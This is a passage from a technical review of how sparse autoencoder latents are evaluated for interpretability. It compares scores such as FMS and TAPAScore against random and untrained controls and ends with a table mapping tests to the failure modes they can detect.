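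Other measures require labeled data. The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) measures how much a classifier's performance on a concept changes when researchers add or remove latents. Another score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much a latent's activations differ between concepts.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compared trained autoencoders with untrained and random controls. MS barely distinguished the trained autoencoders from the controls. FMS failed to do so on images of birds but did better on everyday scenes. The paper's own measure, TAPAScore, separated them most clearly, falling almost to zero for both controls. It uses pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped, and checks whether the latents matched to "striped" switch on.

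None of these studies of explanation-free measures trained autoencoders on a randomised transformer. They used trained language or image models, and their controls replaced the autoencoder or its activations. Heap and colleagues computed token-distribution entropy for random transformers, but this entropy doesn't measure whether a latent's tokens form one concept. Latents from a random transformer could well get high similarity scores, because two occurrences of the same word produce similar activations and would tend to activate the same latents.

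### Which tests can detect which failures

In the table, "no" means the test can't detect the failure because of how the test works, and "untested" means none of the studies discussed here has checked whether it can.

| Test | Mixed weak activations | Missed occurrences | Dense latents | Random model | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test | Yes, with excerpts from every decile | No | Untested | Untested | Untested |
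| Blinded human ratings | Yes, with examples from the whole range | No | Untested | In part: lower ratings for shuffled weights, but the rating scheme favoured the trained model | Untested |
| Logit weights | No | No | In part: they identify the alphabet latents | Yes: 50% accuracy against 74% | Untested |
| Ablation | In part: the Arabic latent, down to half strength | In part: it exposed the "short" latent | In part: some latents affect the model's confidence | Untested | Untested |
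| Pinning, steering and causal editing | No | No | In part: steering with context-binding latents | Untested | In part: frozen decoder 0.55, soft-frozen 0.73, trained 0.72 |
| Output-based explanation scores | No | No | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Similarity of activating images | No: weak activations count for little or nothing | No | Untested | Untested | MS: no. Latent activation coherence: untested |
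| Matching latents to human labels (images) | Untested | Yes: missed images lower the score | Untested | Untested | Yes for an untrained autoencoder, untested for partly random ones |
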